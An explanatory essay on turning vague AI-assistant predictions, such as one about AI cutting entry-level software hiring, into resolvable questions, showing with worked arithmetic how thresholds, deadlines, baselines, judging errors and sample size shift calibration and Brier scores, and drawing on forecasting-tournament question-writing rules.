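# Turning vague AI statements into checkable predictions to measure calibration

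## What must be fixed before a statement can be checked

AI assistants often make predictions in ordinary prose, mostly without numbers. An assistant asked whether a computer science degree is still worth the money might answer, "AI coding tools will probably cut entry-level software hiring significantly over the next few years." To judge whether that "probably" deserves trust, we have to compare the prediction with what later happens, but the sentence doesn't specify which outcomes to look at.

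Forecasters operationalize a vague statement by rewriting it as a claim that someone can later judge true or false by stated rules. The choices they make in rewriting it can determine whether the prediction counts as correct.

### Vague about the event, vague about the confidence

In the assistant's sentence, "cut", "significantly" and "the next few years" leave the event unclear, and "probably" leaves the confidence unclear. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US research organization MITRE, draws this distinction with two forecasts about Iran by the private intelligence company Stratfor. One was that a cleric had a "fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts. The event is reasonably clear, because he either gets a seat or he doesn't, but a reader could take "fair chance" as 20%, 50%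 or 80%. The other was that the nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down". Observers could disagree about whether that had happened even after the crisis was over, since each side might describe a negotiated settlement as the other's retreat.

A statement is hard to prove wrong when its confidence is vague. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a pundit who says that a politician "could get elected" and can then claim to have been right whoever wins. Stating a probability doesn't solve the problem if the event is also vague. A 70% chance of a "significant cut" can't be scored until somebody decides which outcomes count.

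Some people who write forecasts told Lehner and colleagues that strict clarity would keep them from expressing what they meant, and that numbers suggest a precision they don't have. They have a point, because every precise version of the sentence loses part of its meaning. "Significantly" might mean "enough that a new graduate would notice", and no statistical agency publishes data on that.

### What the evaluator has to add

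To make the assistant's sentence checkable, an evaluator must supply:

- a measured quantity, such as job advertisements, new hires or people in work;
- a population, meaning which workers count as entry-level, and where;
- a threshold, the amount of change that counts as "significantly";
- a deadline by which the change must happen;
- a baseline, the value, trend or alternative against which to measure the change;
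- a source whose figures settle the matter;
- a rule for missing or revised data;
- a probability in place of "probably".

Resolution means deciding whether the prediction came true, and the resolution criteria are the written rules and named sources used to decide. If the rules or sources fail, the evaluator can annul the question, which means withdrawing it without an outcome.

A prediction about hiring needs a specified measure, because the most accessible public data count job advertisements or employees, which can move in opposite directions. In October 2026, the headline of Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) paired a 15% rise in US software listings with a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Headcount is probably the better proxy for hiring for now. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal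 Mine?*, traced the weak employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations mainly to reduced hiring and less to departures. They also caution that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

The population must also be fixed, because sources define junior workers differently. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, associates entry-level jobs with zero to one year of required experience, while the payroll study looks at workers aged 22 to 25. A 24-year-old with three years' experience is junior only by age, and a 40-year-old career changer only by experience. By Indeed's classification, only 4.5% of software postings were entry-level in early 2026, so the total number of software postings carries almost no information about junior ones. Forecasters often accept whatever population their source offers. For example,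 Asterisk's *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* asked about developers using a government category that covers all computer and mathematical occupations.

"Significantly" has no obvious numerical threshold. A prediction-market question that begins *Will the number of people employed as software developers in the US* uses a fall of more than 15% between 2023 and 2028. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, instruct their question-writing system to pick the threshold with the highest uncertainty. That is sensible for a tournament, where easy questions waste time, but less so for grading an assistant, because a threshold that makes the question hard may be far from what a listener would take "significantly" to mean.

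Pratt and colleagues point out that without a deadline, a prediction that an event will happen can never resolve as false, because a defender can always reply that it hasn't happened yet. "The next few years" has a milder form of the same defect.

The choice of baseline can change the figure even within a single data series. In mid-2026, US software postings were almost 15% above their late-February 2025 level but about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. In the payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in less exposed ones. The study's headline figure is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Both "down 11%" and "down 19%" are correct, because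 the first compares employment with its own starting level and the second with the growth in less exposed jobs. The headline figure in earlier versions of the study was a third measure, a regression estimate that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so a question written in 2025 about "the study's headline figure" would have changed its meaning while it was still open.

A data source can also change before a question resolves. The data service FRED, which republishes Indeed's index, warns that revised historical numbers may differ significantly from those first reported, so the criteria should say which version counts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks young developers' employment monthly in a sample of firms with five years of payroll history, and that window rolls forward each month. Under that rule, the window will move past November 2022 in late 2027, so a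 question that uses that month as its baseline could lose its starting value before its deadline. Sometimes the data are never collected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect some survey data for October 2025 because of a lapse in government funding. When an expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated, one had to be annulled because the shutdown had halted data collection.

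Evaluators also usually drop the causal part of a prediction without saying so. The assistant predicted that *AI coding tools* would cut hiring, which is a claim about cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their own findings as descriptive facts, not causal estimates, and a monthly index cannot establish cause either. An evaluator who grades only whether hiring fell will give the assistant credit even if interest rates caused the fall. That may be acceptable, but it makes the graded claim weaker than the original.

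### Two fair versions of one sentence

Suppose the assistant made its statement in December 2026 and the evaluator provisionally reads "probably" as 70%. Here is a version based on headcount:

> There is a 70% chance that Stanford's Canaries dashboard will show employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 at least 20% lower in November 2029 than in November 2026. Both values come from the first release that includes November 2029. If no such release appears by June 30, 2030, the evaluator annuls the question.

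And one based on advertisements:

> There is a 70% chance that the average number of entry-level software development postings on Indeed in the US, as Indeed Hiring Lab classifies them, will be at least 20% lower in the fourth quarter of 2029 than in the fourth quarter of 2026. Both values come from the first Hiring Lab publication that allows the two quarters to be compared using the same classification method. If none appears by June 30, 2030, the evaluator voids the question.

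The two versions have the same threshold and probability and nearly the same dates, and a reasonable listener could accept either, but they can resolve differently. If companies keep advertising junior jobs but fill few of them, the headcount version comes true and the advertisement version fails. If companies stop advertising and recruit directly from internships, the opposite could happen. The advertisement version is closer to the word "hiring", but it is more likely to be annulled, because the seniority breakdown given in a 2026 article may not be available in 2030.

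### Scoring the forecasts

A speaker is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they make at 70% come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The software forecast at 70% would have a squared error of 0.09 if it came true and 0.49 if it failed, so the choice between headcount and advertisements could by itself change that error by 0.40.

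The table shows scores for ten invented forecasts by an assistant. The last column is for a rival who always forecasts 40%, the overall frequency of the events.

| Forecast | Assistant's probability | Outcome | Assistant's squared gap | Squared gap at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | happened | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 80% | happened | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 80% | happened | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 80% | did not | 0.64 | 0.16 |
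| 5 | 80% | did not | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 20% | happened | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 20% | did not | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 20% | did not | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 20% | did not | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20% | did not | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Only three of the assistant's five 80% claims came true, so it was overconfident at that level. The rival is perfectly calibrated but scores worse because its forecasts contain no information about which events will happen. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes the general point that a forecast of the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative.

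Bosse and colleagues write the Brier score as calibration error, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency in each group, which is 0.02 here. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. On their 1,499 real questions, GPT-5 Mini had slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149), because it discriminated less well. Many papers call discrimination "refinement", but usage varies. More refinement is better for Bosse and colleagues, while the refinement score in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) is a kind of error, so less is better.

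A forecaster can even achieve perfect calibration by being vague. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends calibration to forecasts given as ranges, which pass if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" passes every time, and the pundit's "could get elected" is much the same forecast in words.

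The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Under the definition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, a forecaster facing such a rule gets the best expected score only by reporting their true judgment. For the Brier score this takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

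and the first term on the right vanishes only when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%. Drop the squaring and the incentive goes wrong: with a plain average gap, the same person expects 0.42 from the truth and 0.30 from claiming certainty.

This protection assumes that the forecaster knows which question will be graded. Suppose a person assigns 70% to the headcount version and 50% to the advertisement version. If they sincerely report 70% with headcount in mind, but the evaluator grades them on advertisements, their expected penalty is 0.29. Reporting 50% would have reduced it to 0.25.

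A sincere speaker can be badly calibrated, because the probabilities they state match their beliefs, which may not match the world. Someone can also mislead while being perfectly calibrated, for example by answering 40% each time despite knowing all ten outcomes in the table.

### Why one statement is not enough

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast claimed certainty. The assistant's 70% software forecast could fail even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. It could also come true when the right probability was 95% or 40%.

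A small set of claims reveals little about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated speaker makes ten independent claims at 70%, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time. With 100 such claims, 60 or fewer will come true only about 2% of the time, so a record that poor starts to be evidence of poor calibration. Bosse and colleagues give this as a main reason for generating questions by machine, because telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one takes outcomes from many questions. In the table, if forecast 4 had come true, four of the five 80% claims would have succeeded and the assistant's calibration would have been perfect.

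The claims also need to be reasonably independent. An evaluator could rewrite the software sentence in ten ways, with different thresholds and data sources, and collect ten outcomes, but one recession could decide all ten. The outcomes would show how much the verdict depends on the wording, and very little about whether the assistant's "probably" claims come true as often as that word implies.

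## How threshold, deadline and baseline change the score: the arithmetic

The arithmetic below shows how much an evaluator's choice of criteria can change a calibration score. The hiring figures are invented and cover many similar predictions, such as predictions about different occupations or countries, because one outcome is not enough to estimate a frequency.

Suppose an assistant says "probably" in all of these predictions, the evaluator reads the word as 70%, and under the chosen criteria the events happen with frequency *q*. The formula that showed the Brier score to be a proper scoring rule also applies here, with the frequency *q* in place of the forecaster's belief. It gives an average squared error of

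$$(0.70-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which novices judged medical images, derives the same expression for any stated probability.

The first term, (0.70 − *q*)², is the calibration part of the Brier score. Once the evaluator has settled on 70%, this term depends only on *q*. Because *q* depends on the criteria, the same statements can make the assistant look well or badly calibrated.

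The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the score a forecaster would get by stating the event's frequency every time. It peaks at 0.25 when *q* is 50% and falls towards zero as *q* approaches 0% or 100%. Criteria that make the event very rare or very common can therefore improve the total score while making calibration worse.

### Threshold and baseline

Suppose the fall in junior hiring follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so hiring rises in about one case in six. The assistant said that hiring will "probably fall significantly". The table shows five ways to read that statement.

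| What counts as true | Frequency | 70% is | Calibration part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 84% | 14 points too low | 0.020 | 0.153 |
| A fall of more than 5% | 69% | 1 point too high | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| A fall of more than 10% | 50% | 20 points too high | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| A fall of more than 20% | 16% | 54 points too high | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| A faster fall than the 6% already under way | 66% | 4 points too high | 0.002 | 0.228 |

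The assistant is almost perfectly calibrated with a threshold of 5% but very overconfident with one of 20%. Counting any fall gives the best total score, even though calibration is worse than at 5%, because an event that happens 84% of the time is easier to predict.

The threshold matters most when it is near the expected outcome. If the standard deviation were 5% instead of 10%, moving the threshold from 5% to 10% would cut the frequency from 84% to 50%. Bosse and colleagues pick the most uncertain threshold, which here would be 10%, where the odds are even. Applying that rule to sentences an assistant had already written would make every "probably" look about 20 points overconfident.

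High thresholds also fill a test with rare events, on which forecasting skill barely affects the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but has no insight into the even-odds questions scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, which looks better. Brier scores from question sets with different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

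The last row of the table changes the baseline. If hiring was already falling by 6%, a listener could reasonably take "AI will cut hiring" to mean that it will fall faster than that. Under this reading, the frequency drops from 84% to 66%, and the assistant goes from underconfident to slightly overconfident, although the number of jobs is the same under both readings. The 6% is an estimate, and an evaluator who put the existing decline at 4% would get a frequency of 73%, while one who put it at 8% would get 58%.

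Whether a fall meets the threshold also depends on the baseline. With a 15% threshold, "fell significantly" would be false for the payroll study's "down 11%" and true for its "down 19%".

### Deadline

Now take a prediction that some event will happen, such as a large employer ending its graduate programme. Assume the chance is the same every day until it happens, with even odds that it happens within 24 months. The probability that it has happened after *t* months is then

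$$1-2^{-t/24}.$$

The event has about a 16% chance of happening within 6 months, 29% within 12, 50% within 24 and 75% within 48. If "probably" is read as 70%, an assistant that said the event would "probably" happen "soon" looks 54 points overconfident with the 6-month deadline and 5 points underconfident with the 48-month one. The 70% matches the event's chance when the deadline is about 42 months.

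Evaluators who want quick results have a reason to choose short deadlines, which make speakers look overconfident when they predict change and underconfident when they predict that nothing will happen. "There will probably be no such closure" is right 84% of the time over 6 months but only 25% of the time over 48 months.

Assuming a constant chance suits accidents better than official procedures, which take a minimum amount of time. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as false. For such events, a short deadline lowers the frequency even more than the formula implies.

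The formula also applies only if the event counts whenever it happens before the deadline. The headcount question in the previous section compares one month with another. A later date doesn't necessarily make it more likely to come true, because hiring could fall and then recover. For events that count at any time before the deadline, an evaluator can see the deadline's effect by writing a deadline ladder, a set of questions that differ only in the deadline. Prediction markets sometimes price such ladders.

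### How large these shifts are

Real differences between models are small compared with the effect of moving the threshold. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, the calibration part of the Brier score ranged from 0.013 for the best of five model combinations to 0.026 for the worst. Moving the hiring threshold from 5% to 10% adds 0.040 for the claims read as 70%. If these were a quarter of everything the assistant predicted, and nothing else changed, the overall figure would rise by 0.010, which is still most of the gap between the best and worst combinations.

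Training changes scores by a similar amount. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, rewarding it with five proper scoring rules in turn. On 965 new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Expected calibration error, which averages the distance between stated probability and observed frequency without squaring it, fell from 11 points to between 4 and 10. The same threshold change, from 5% to 10%, moves that distance by about 19 points for the affected claims.

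The choice of criteria can change how assistants rank, even when all of them are scored on the same criteria. The ranking is unaffected if two assistants express the same confidence. But suppose one assistant's statement amounts to a probability of 70% and another's to 50%. The first scores better if the event happens more than 60% of the time, and the second scores better if it happens less often. In the hiring example, the ranking switches at a threshold of about 7.5%, so an evaluator who chose 5% and one who chose 10% would rank the two assistants differently.

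Adjusting the assistant's probabilities afterwards helps only if the criteria stay the same. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that if someone says 80% about images that show cancerous cells only 60% of the time, a decision-maker should treat that 80% as 60%. By the same logic, an evaluator using the 10% threshold could conclude that the assistant's "probably" means 50%. But that correction would badly mislead a user who only cared whether hiring fell at all, because the frequency for that event is 84%.

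### Claims that drop out

Some statements are so vague that an evaluator may leave them out. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, each with 80% confidence. Forty are precise, and 32 of these (80%) come true. The other 60 are vague, and on a fair reading 36 of them (60%) come true. Over all 100 claims, the assistant is right 68% of the time, so it is 12 points overconfident. If the evaluator drops the vague claims, the assistant appears perfectly calibrated because 80% of the remaining claims come true.

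Dropping vague claims can also bias the score the other way and hide underconfidence, because some of them are very safe ("the market will continue to evolve"). If 54 of the 60 had come true, the assistant would have been right 86% of the time overall.

Excluding awkward cases is normal. Turtel and colleagues leave out questions that nobody can resolve unambiguously, which is reasonable for comparing models on the same set of written questions. Applied to an assistant's own prose, the same rule would favour the sentences that the assistant had made precise. Software that extracts claims from longer answers can also drop some claims.

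An evaluator can at least calculate how much the unscored claims could matter. In the example, 32 of the 100 claims are known to be true and 60 are unscored, so the overall accuracy is between 32% and 92%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but reporting only the 80% would greatly overstate what the evaluator knows.

Claims can also drop out of the score because of when the evaluator checks them. If the events above have a 48-month deadline and the evaluator checks after 12 months, about 29% have happened, and the other claims are still pending because their deadline hasn't passed. Scoring only the settled claims makes 100% of them true, while counting the pending ones as false gives about 29%. The eventual figure is 75%.

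Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published tests. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had already resolved. One question was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which can resolve as true at any time but as false only in 2036. They recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have verified any possible outcome by the time of grading. For the hiring predictions, this means waiting for the deadline before scoring any claim, even one that has already come true.

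Relying on the news to find outcomes adds another bias, because journalists mostly write about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in the year. Before it closed, its third-quarter revenue was sensible to forecast, and the answer is zero, but an evaluator who later builds questions from news articles is unlikely to include it. A prediction about hiring at a company that has closed could be left out in the same way.

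### Wrong outcomes

Even when the criteria are clear, whoever decides what happened will sometimes get it wrong. If the chance of error is *e* for true and false claims alike, a true frequency *q* appears as

$$e+(1-2e)q,$$

an expression that Paleka and colleagues use in an appendix. With a 5% error rate, which is about what Bosse and colleagues measured for their automated resolver, a frequency of 95% appears as 90.5%. A perfectly calibrated speaker who says 95% therefore looks 4.5 points overconfident. A frequency of 70% appears as 68%, and 50% does not change, so symmetric errors do the most damage to the most confident claims.

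Grading errors also change which forecast scores best on average, so they can teach a model to report less confidence than it has. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who believes 95% and knows about the errors should report 90.5% under the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the recorded outcome approaches zero. Paleka and colleagues show that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster under the logarithmic score does better by never going beyond certain limits. With 5% errors, these limits work out at about 9% and 91%.

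The errors need not be symmetric. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This raises the measured rate when the true rate is below 75% and lowers it when the true rate is above 75%. Such a judge would find that hiring fell by more than 20% in about 40% of cases, when it did in 16%, so the assistant would look 30 points overconfident instead of 54. This leniency seems likely with vague predictions, since a judge can easily decide that a fall of 17% was close enough.

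If the evaluator knows both error rates, the correction is simple. Let *a* be the share of false claims the judge accepts and *b* the share of true claims it rejects. The true frequency is then

$$\frac{\text{observed frequency}-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Here 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 17%, which matches the true figure apart from rounding. But *a* and *b* are hard to estimate because people have to check a sample of cases. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with this judge and an observed rate of 30%, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 checked cases, even with unlimited AI judgments. That is for a single frequency, and calibration needs one at each probability level.

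*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) extends this kind of correction to calibration error. It shows that neither collecting more cases nor taking a majority vote generally removes the bias. Three judges with 5% error rates would reach a wrong majority only 0.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 5% of the time if all three misread the criteria in the same way.

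One experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles that several people had labelled, sometimes wrongly. Adjusting a model's probabilities to fit the average human label cut its measured calibration error from 2.8 points to 0.5, but made its calibration worse when measured against the dataset's original reference labels.

Their correction assumes that, given the true outcome, the chance of a judging error doesn't depend on the forecast. I expect vague predictions to break this assumption, because judges probably err most when the outcome is close to the threshold, and those may well be the cases where the forecaster was unsure.

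### How many claims it takes

Suppose now that the criteria are settled and the outcomes are correct. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a frequency *p* measured on *n* independent questions as

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

If one speaker's 70% claims come true 70% of the time and another's come true 60% of the time, we should have enough claims for the 10-point gap to be at least two standard errors before we try to tell them apart. Setting 0.10 = 2√(0.21/*n*) gives *n* = 84 claims.

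Even 84 claims would detect the speaker's overconfidence only about half the time, because their measured frequency is as likely to land above 60% as below it. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 175 claims. Comparing two speakers takes more, about 360 claims from each by the standard approximation, because both frequencies are uncertain. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements this approximation for comparing language models.

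In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), Nikos Bosse used simulations to compare a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with others whose probabilities contained random errors. With 100 independent questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question comparisons.

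Claims from the same answer are rarely independent, which further increases the number of claims needed. If each answer supplies *m* claims and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many claims. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs 252 claims instead of 84, drawn from about 50 answers.

The strength of the correlation depends on the material. Qiu (2026) measured it on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. It was 0.74 for school maths problems generated from shared templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. For the maths problems, the standard deviation of a score based on 100 problems was 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. With five claims per answer, the number of claims needed would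 rise from 84 to about 330 at the maths correlation, or 96 at the programming one. Five predictions about one industry seem closer to the maths problems, but that is a guess.

The usual remedy is to estimate uncertainty with the whole answer as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings. The method needs a reasonable number of answers. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one repository, the intervals from this kind of resampling never contained the true score.

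Answers to different questions can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. A forecaster who treats the election result as certain has a good chance of beating a calibrated rival on nearly all of them, and an equally good chance of doing terribly. Spreading the forecasts over several periods, with different starting dates, makes it less likely that this kind of luck will be mistaken for skill.

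### Remedies and their limits

Fixing the criteria before anyone knows the outcome prevents the most obvious abuse. If hiring falls by 12%, an evaluator who chooses the threshold afterwards can make the prediction true by picking 10% or false by picking 20%. But choosing 10% in advance does not make it a better reading of "significantly" than 5%. An evaluator who knows how confident the assistant usually sounds can also guess which threshold will improve the assistant's score, so it is safer if whoever writes the criteria sees the prediction only with the word "probably" removed.

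Another option is to score several reasonable readings and report the range. For the four thresholds in the table, that would be "between 14 points underconfident and 54 points overconfident". A range this wide shows that the sentence was too vague to support a verdict. More data would not narrow the range. With 8,400 independent claims, the standard error falls to half a point, but the frequencies at the 5% and 10% thresholds are still 19 points apart.

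Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem with AI judges. In two applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt were 53 to 70% too small, and the resulting confidence intervals became less reliable as the data grew. Averaging the evaluation over such choices also cut the room for gaming a benchmark by roughly 43%.

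The result of averaging over readings depends on the order of the steps. If each of the four thresholds gets equal weight, the average frequency is 55%, and its squared gap from 70% is 0.023. Scoring each threshold separately and then averaging the squared gaps gives 0.088. The difference, 0.065, is the variance of the frequency across readings, which measures how much the frequency changes with the threshold. An evaluator could report 0.023 as miscalibration and 0.065 as vagueness. Both numbers still depend on which readings the evaluator includes and how much weight each gets. For example, adding an extreme threshold of 40% would make almost any speaker look worse.

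The evaluator could instead ask the speaker what they meant. This respects the speaker's intention and is often natural when the speaker is a person. But a speaker who understands the subject can choose criteria to fit the confidence they have already expressed. In the hiring example, a threshold of 4.8% gives the claim a probability of exactly 70%, which matches "probably". A speaker who had said "almost certainly", read as 95%, could say they only meant that hiring would not rise by more than 6.4%, and would also be perfectly calibrated. A language model may also produce a new interpretation when asked, one that may not match whatever led to the original sentence.

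The evaluator could prevent this by asking for the criteria before the speaker gives any probability, or by choosing several thresholds and asking for a probability at each. Both methods test forecasting more cleanly, but they no longer test the sentence that the user read. A user who took "significantly" to mean 20% was misled even if the assistant had 5% in mind.

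## Questions written in advance: forecasting tournaments and automated pipelines

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers fix the threshold, the deadline and the source that will settle the question before anyone gives a probability. They score the forecasts once they know the outcome. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs such contests for people and AI systems. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a tournament funded by US intelligence, sells forecasts by "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with superforecasters. These organizations' rules are a natural starting point for grading an AI assistant.

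### Writing a question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the future could say definitively whether the event happened, without asking the question's author what it meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" also fails, because countries now rarely declare war and may call the fighting a "special military operation". The assistant's prediction about entry-level hiring fails too, because a clairvoyant with every employer's records for 2029 would still have to ask which workers count as entry-level and how large a fall is significant.

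A question can pass this test and still be impossible to resolve if nobody collects the data needed to settle it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%. The first came with a warning that the US has no routine surveillance of colds across the population, so a halving might be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read, which is a wider range than the gap between the two AI forecasts.

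Metaculus asks question authors to name an authoritative source, preferably figures that a reliable body publishes regularly, and to say what happens if publication stops. They should also think of borderline cases and state how each would resolve. Metaculus rejects most questions that its staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Only staff can decide the outcome, so authors can't rule on their own questions, and Metaculus strongly discourages changes once forecasting has opened. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators also check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria beneath it. An evaluator who converts "significantly" into "at least 20%" needs the same check, since readers of the results may see only the headline.

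Even everyday words need definitions. Good Judgment's "What's a month?" (August 2025) uses a disagreement on CNBC about Tesla shares to explain why wording must be exact. According to FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" has at least three readings. A press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they might come months apart.

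A question with precise criteria can still resolve incorrectly. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as false. The essay *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such criteria well specified but misaligned. It also describes the opposite failure, a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to make the bet's criteria more specific.

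There was too little room for judgment in the missile question and too much in the restaurant bet. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles, with a procedure for settling details later. Principles would have handled the missile launch better, because anyone applying the question's evident purpose would have resolved it as true. But principles give more power to whoever resolves the question, so written details are safer if that person wants a particular result, as an evaluator with a view about an AI company might.

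### Clusters of narrow questions

Metaculus suggests replacing a broad question that fails the clairvoyance test with several specific ones. For a question about US decline, it proposes asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its position as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. As written, only the first has a deadline, so the other two would need one before they could resolve as false.

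A cluster of questions covers more of the original meaning than one question can, but somebody has to decide how to combine the answers, and that rule is another threshold. Suppose three events are independent and each has a 30% chance. At least one will happen 66% of the time, at least two 22%, and all three about 3%. A pundit whose "probably" is read as 70% looks well calibrated if one event is enough to count as US decline, and very overconfident if two are required. Scoring the three questions separately avoids the problem only if the pundit gives a probability for each.

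*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends choosing indicators that correlate strongly with the broad outcome but weakly with each other. In its example, which is close to the hiring prediction, experts in 2015 had nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. Weakly correlated indicators carry more information, but they make the rule for combining them matter more. If the three events above always happened together, every rule would give 30%.

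### Rigour against relevance

Karger and his co-authors use clusters to manage what they call the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and objectively often have a debatable connection to what policymakers want to know, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, or never resolve.

Rigour matters because a forecast nobody can resolve produces no data on calibration, however important its subject. It also exposes confusion between similar questions. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls a tournament question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong political views read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. Investigators did find evidence of polonium, but it could have got there without Israel killing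 him, and the best forecasters had considered those other possibilities.

The same case also supports the other side, because most people who cared about the investigation wanted to know how Arafat died, and a perfect forecast of the laboratory result would not have told them. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists this gap between what is forecast and what people want to know as one of two obstacles to using forecasting methods in practical decisions. Good Judgment says in *Not So Fast* that it collects question topics from real decision-makers because forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". The ForecastBench questions it cites include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

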